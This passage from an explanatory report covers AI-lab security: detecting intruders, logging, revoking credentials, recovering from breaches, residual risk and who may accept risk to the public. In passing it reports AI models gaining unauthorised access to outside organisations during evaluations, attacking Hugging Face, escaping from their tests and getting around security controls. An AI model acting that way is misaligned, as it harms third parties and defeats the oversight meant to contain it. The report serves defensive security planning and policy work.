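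Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) rates eight of its 28 findings as highly severe, because attackers could have used them to get around the privacy guarantees. One was that the hardware's proof of its identity was not guaranteed to be recent, according to the list of findings in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025). Twelve findings were only informational. CyberInsider (2026) reports that Meta dealt with all 28 before it released the service.

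If two teams search independently and every flaw is equally easy to find, the total number of flaws is roughly the two teams' counts multiplied together, divided by the number of flaws both found. Suppose the two firms, with 21 and 28 findings, had 14 in common (an invented figure). The estimate would be 21 × 28 ÷ 14 = 42 flaws, of which the firms found 35 and missed seven. If they had only seven in common, the estimate would be 84, and they would have missed 42. In practice some flaws are harder to find than others, and both teams tend to miss those, so the true number is probably higher. A company that pays for two audits should still compare the lists, because a small overlap suggests that many flaws remain.

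### Noticing an intruder

Preparing for a breach starts with logs, because without them the company can't tell what an intruder took. RAND wants every sensitive action, from SL2 up, recorded in a system where entries can be added but not changed. At SL4, the entries travel over a one-way hardware link to a separate network, so even someone who controls the main network can't edit them. Such a link would have stopped the attacker who got into LiteLLM in October from deleting the records of his jobs.

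The company must also keep its logs long enough to investigate incidents that it discovers months later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how a review of old test transcripts revealed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports on a larger search, in which Anthropic flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. In August, Anthropic discovered an incident from January, which a company that deletes its logs after 90 days would have missed. But long-kept logs of private conversations are worth stealing, so they need strong protection.

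Decoys, such as a fake weights file, rarely cause false alarms. RAND includes them from SL3 and would keep them secret from most employees, since an insider who knew about them could avoid them. It also notes that many experts consider decoys ineffective. A decoy is cheap enough to be worth trying, but a lack of alerts from it doesn't mean that no attacker is present.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that intruders went unnoticed for a median of 11 days in the intrusions it investigated in 2024. The median was 10 days when the victim discovered the intrusion itself and 26 days when an outsider, such as the police, reported it. These figures can't include intruders whom nobody has discovered. Some breaches also go unnoticed for much longer than the median, as when the CIA took about a year to notice the loss of its hacking tools.

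Whether detection within 11 days is fast enough depends on how quickly data can leave. At 1 megabit a second, a thief can copy about 119 gigabytes in 11 days and 281 gigabytes in 26 days. The most useful tenth of a two-terabyte model is 200 gigabytes, so the thief could copy all of it in 26 days but not in 11. Without a limit on outgoing data, no realistic improvement in detection would prevent the theft.

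The company should also monitor what its own systems do to others. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used its own AI to detect and stop the intrusion before OpenAI got in touch, according to Lewis Silkin.

### Revoking, isolating, rebuilding and telling others

Once a company has found an intruder, it has to revoke every credential the intruder may have seen or created. This is difficult in practice. The October attack on LiteLLM began with a single exposed key that nobody had revoked. A company should therefore practise by replacing all its keys on a chosen day and recording which programs break and how long the work takes, because an intruder could keep access for that long in a real breach.

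Isolation means cutting the affected machines off from everything else. Investigators sometimes prefer to watch an intruder for a few days to learn what else he controls. That can make sense on an office network, but not near the weights, because he may finish copying them in the meantime. The company should decide in advance who may disconnect the machines, so that responders don't have to wait for the chief executive's permission.

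After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models in its research clusters from doing any work that could run code or reach the internet. It restored a limited, more secure way to run code fairly quickly, then examined each project before letting it resume. OpenAI says its stricter security has caused great cost and delays to its research. A company can reduce such costs and delays by deciding before a breach which work is essential and how to do it safely.

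The company then rebuilds the affected machines from copies that the intruder could not have changed, which RAND calls gold images. It stores each copy as read-only, records its fingerprint and frequently compares the running software with it. A difference may come from an attack or only a careless change, but either needs correcting. The copy also has to be older than the intrusion, so a company that discovers in August a break-in that happened in January needs a copy from the previous year.

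Rebuilding is easier if agents make changes that people can undo. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) designs protections for agents that manage servers, assuming that an attacker already controls the agent. The agent would submit its changes as proposals that people could review and later reverse. The paper doesn't measure how well this works. Some actions also can't be undone, such as sending an email.

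Finally, the company has to tell those who can limit the damage: customers whose keys the intruder saw, suppliers who may be the next target, the police and the regulator. Developers who have signed the EU's code of practice must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights, within five days of becoming aware of it. If a developer takes seven months to notice the breach, this deadline does little for anyone at risk in the meantime.

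### What recovery can't undo

A good recovery plan helps with some losses far more than with others.

| What the attacker did | What the company can do afterwards |
|---|---|
| Shut down the service | Rebuild it from clean copies |
| Stole a key | Replace the key, then look for what the thief did with it |
| Tampered with the model | Return to an earlier version, if it has one that it can trust |
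| Released poisoned software | Withdraw it and warn customers, whose stolen passwords stay stolen |
| Copied customers' conversations | Warn the customers |
| Copied a research secret | Almost nothing |
| Copied the weights | Prepare others for misuse; it can't get the copy back |

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could do this because the model ran on its own machines. If a thief had copied the weights, deactivating the original would not have disabled the copy.

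Suppose an outage costs a company $2 million a day and rehearsals cut the recovery time from 20 days to 5 (invented figures). The rehearsals save $30 million per breach. But if a thief has already copied model weights worth $500 million, rehearsals save almost none of that value. For weights, the company should spend most of its budget on keeping thieves out, slowing the copying and noticing it early. For a service that customers use, it can reasonably spend more on recovery.

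Sometimes the two goals conflict. At SL5, RAND forbids any backup way to recover the keys that protect the weights, because a thief could use it. If the staff lose such a key, the company loses the data for good. RAND also wants the company to leave a system down rather than break a security rule to repair it. A hospital could not accept such rules, but the owner of a dangerous model might rather lose its own copy than let someone else have one.

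A company can still reduce the harm after a theft, for instance by helping others fix the software flaws that the stolen model could find, but only if it discovers the theft in time.

### Accepting, reducing or avoiding the risk

Residual risk is what remains after the chosen protections are in place. The company can accept it, reduce it further or avoid it by giving up the activity that causes it. It can also buy insurance, which pays the company but doesn't prevent the harm. RAND asks for a register of known risks from SL3 upwards. Each entry should record who accepted the risk, the evidence behind the decision and the date the acceptance expires. Acceptance should expire because a risk that was acceptable before attackers had AI tools may not be acceptable afterwards.

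OpenAI took steps to reduce the risk from Astra and also delayed some of its work. In August 2026, it said the model might be able to carry out critical cyberattacks and paused some internal work with it, ITPro reports. According to CPO Magazine, OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on every model it planned to deploy, and spent the time on smaller training runs and testing its safeguards. It began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training, and promised to involve government agencies and outside safety organisations in testing.

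On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold. With the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it only in a limited form, and in doing so accepted the remaining risk under rules it had written itself.

Delaying a model's release reduces the risk of misuse by customers but does much less to prevent theft, since a spy can steal the weights as soon as they exist. A spy may also prefer a model that nobody outside the company has seen. To avoid the risk of theft altogether, the company has to postpone training until its security is ready, or not build the model.

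Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on whose losses count. In an invented example, a company could wait six months for better defences, which would reduce the chance of theft over the model's useful life from 20% to 8%. Waiting would cost the company $150 million in lost sales. A theft would cause $2 billion of damage, $300 million of it to the company.

| Whose losses count | Expected loss avoided by waiting | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
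|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 12% of $2 billion = $240 million | $150 million | Wait |
| Only the company's | 12% of $300 million = $36 million | $150 million | Train now |

The company can calculate correctly and still make a choice that is wrong for everyone else. But waiting achieves less if a less careful competitor builds the same model in those six months.

### Who may accept a risk to the public

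People outside the company usually have no say in whether it accepts a risk that falls on them. As of late 2026, developers still make most of these decisions.

There is a reasonable case for leaving this decision to developers. A developer knows its systems better than any official and can act within hours. Publishing every weakness would also help attackers, and Anthropic's disclosures show that a company can investigate itself and publish embarrassing results. But the developer profits from going ahead, and outsiders can't fully check its reasoning. For example, Anthropic's assessment of catastrophic risk from its models has an appendix on the security of the weights, but the public version leaves out another appendix entirely.

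Outside auditors can see material that the public can't. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used non-public Anthropic documents to review the part of the company's February 2026 risk report that rated the risk from automated research as very low. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report didn't adequately support this rating. This shows that an auditor with access can disagree in public, though not that the risk was high.

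However, Anthropic invited this review, and a developer that expects criticism can choose not to invite one. An audit also covers the system only as it was on one date, and it can create new risks. ITPro reports that incorrect settings at one outside testing firm, Irregular, may explain how several companies' models escaped from their tests.

A legal duty would also bind developers who would rather not be examined. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models, including the rules on security and on reporting serious incidents. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report certain serious incidents within 15 days of discovering them. It also requires them to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but lets each developer choose its own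 level of protection.

The Next Web reports that OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt written notice whenever a model gets around security controls. Researchers then said that OpenAI's own agents had used at least ten sites the company had not disclosed. *AI Integrity* proposes that the government fund regular red-team exercises at leading developers, and suggests making the exercises compulsory by the third year for developers with large federal contracts or a role in critical infrastructure.

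A legal duty to report incidents can discourage a company from looking for them, since the deadline starts only when it finds one. Legislators can reduce this problem by requiring specific work, such as keeping logs that nobody can alter, searching them regularly and letting an independent team attack the whole system. These requirements would also meet much of the usual objection that laws age quickly and reward paperwork. Developers would still decide how to build the defences, but they would no longer be the only judges of whether the defences are good enough.

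Even such a law might apply too late. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model that is on the EU market, but the risk of theft begins when the developer trains the model, possibly many months before any customer sees it. Withdrawing the model wouldn't retrieve a stolen copy. A rule meant to let the public refuse this risk would have to apply before training starts, when officials know least about what the model will be able to do.
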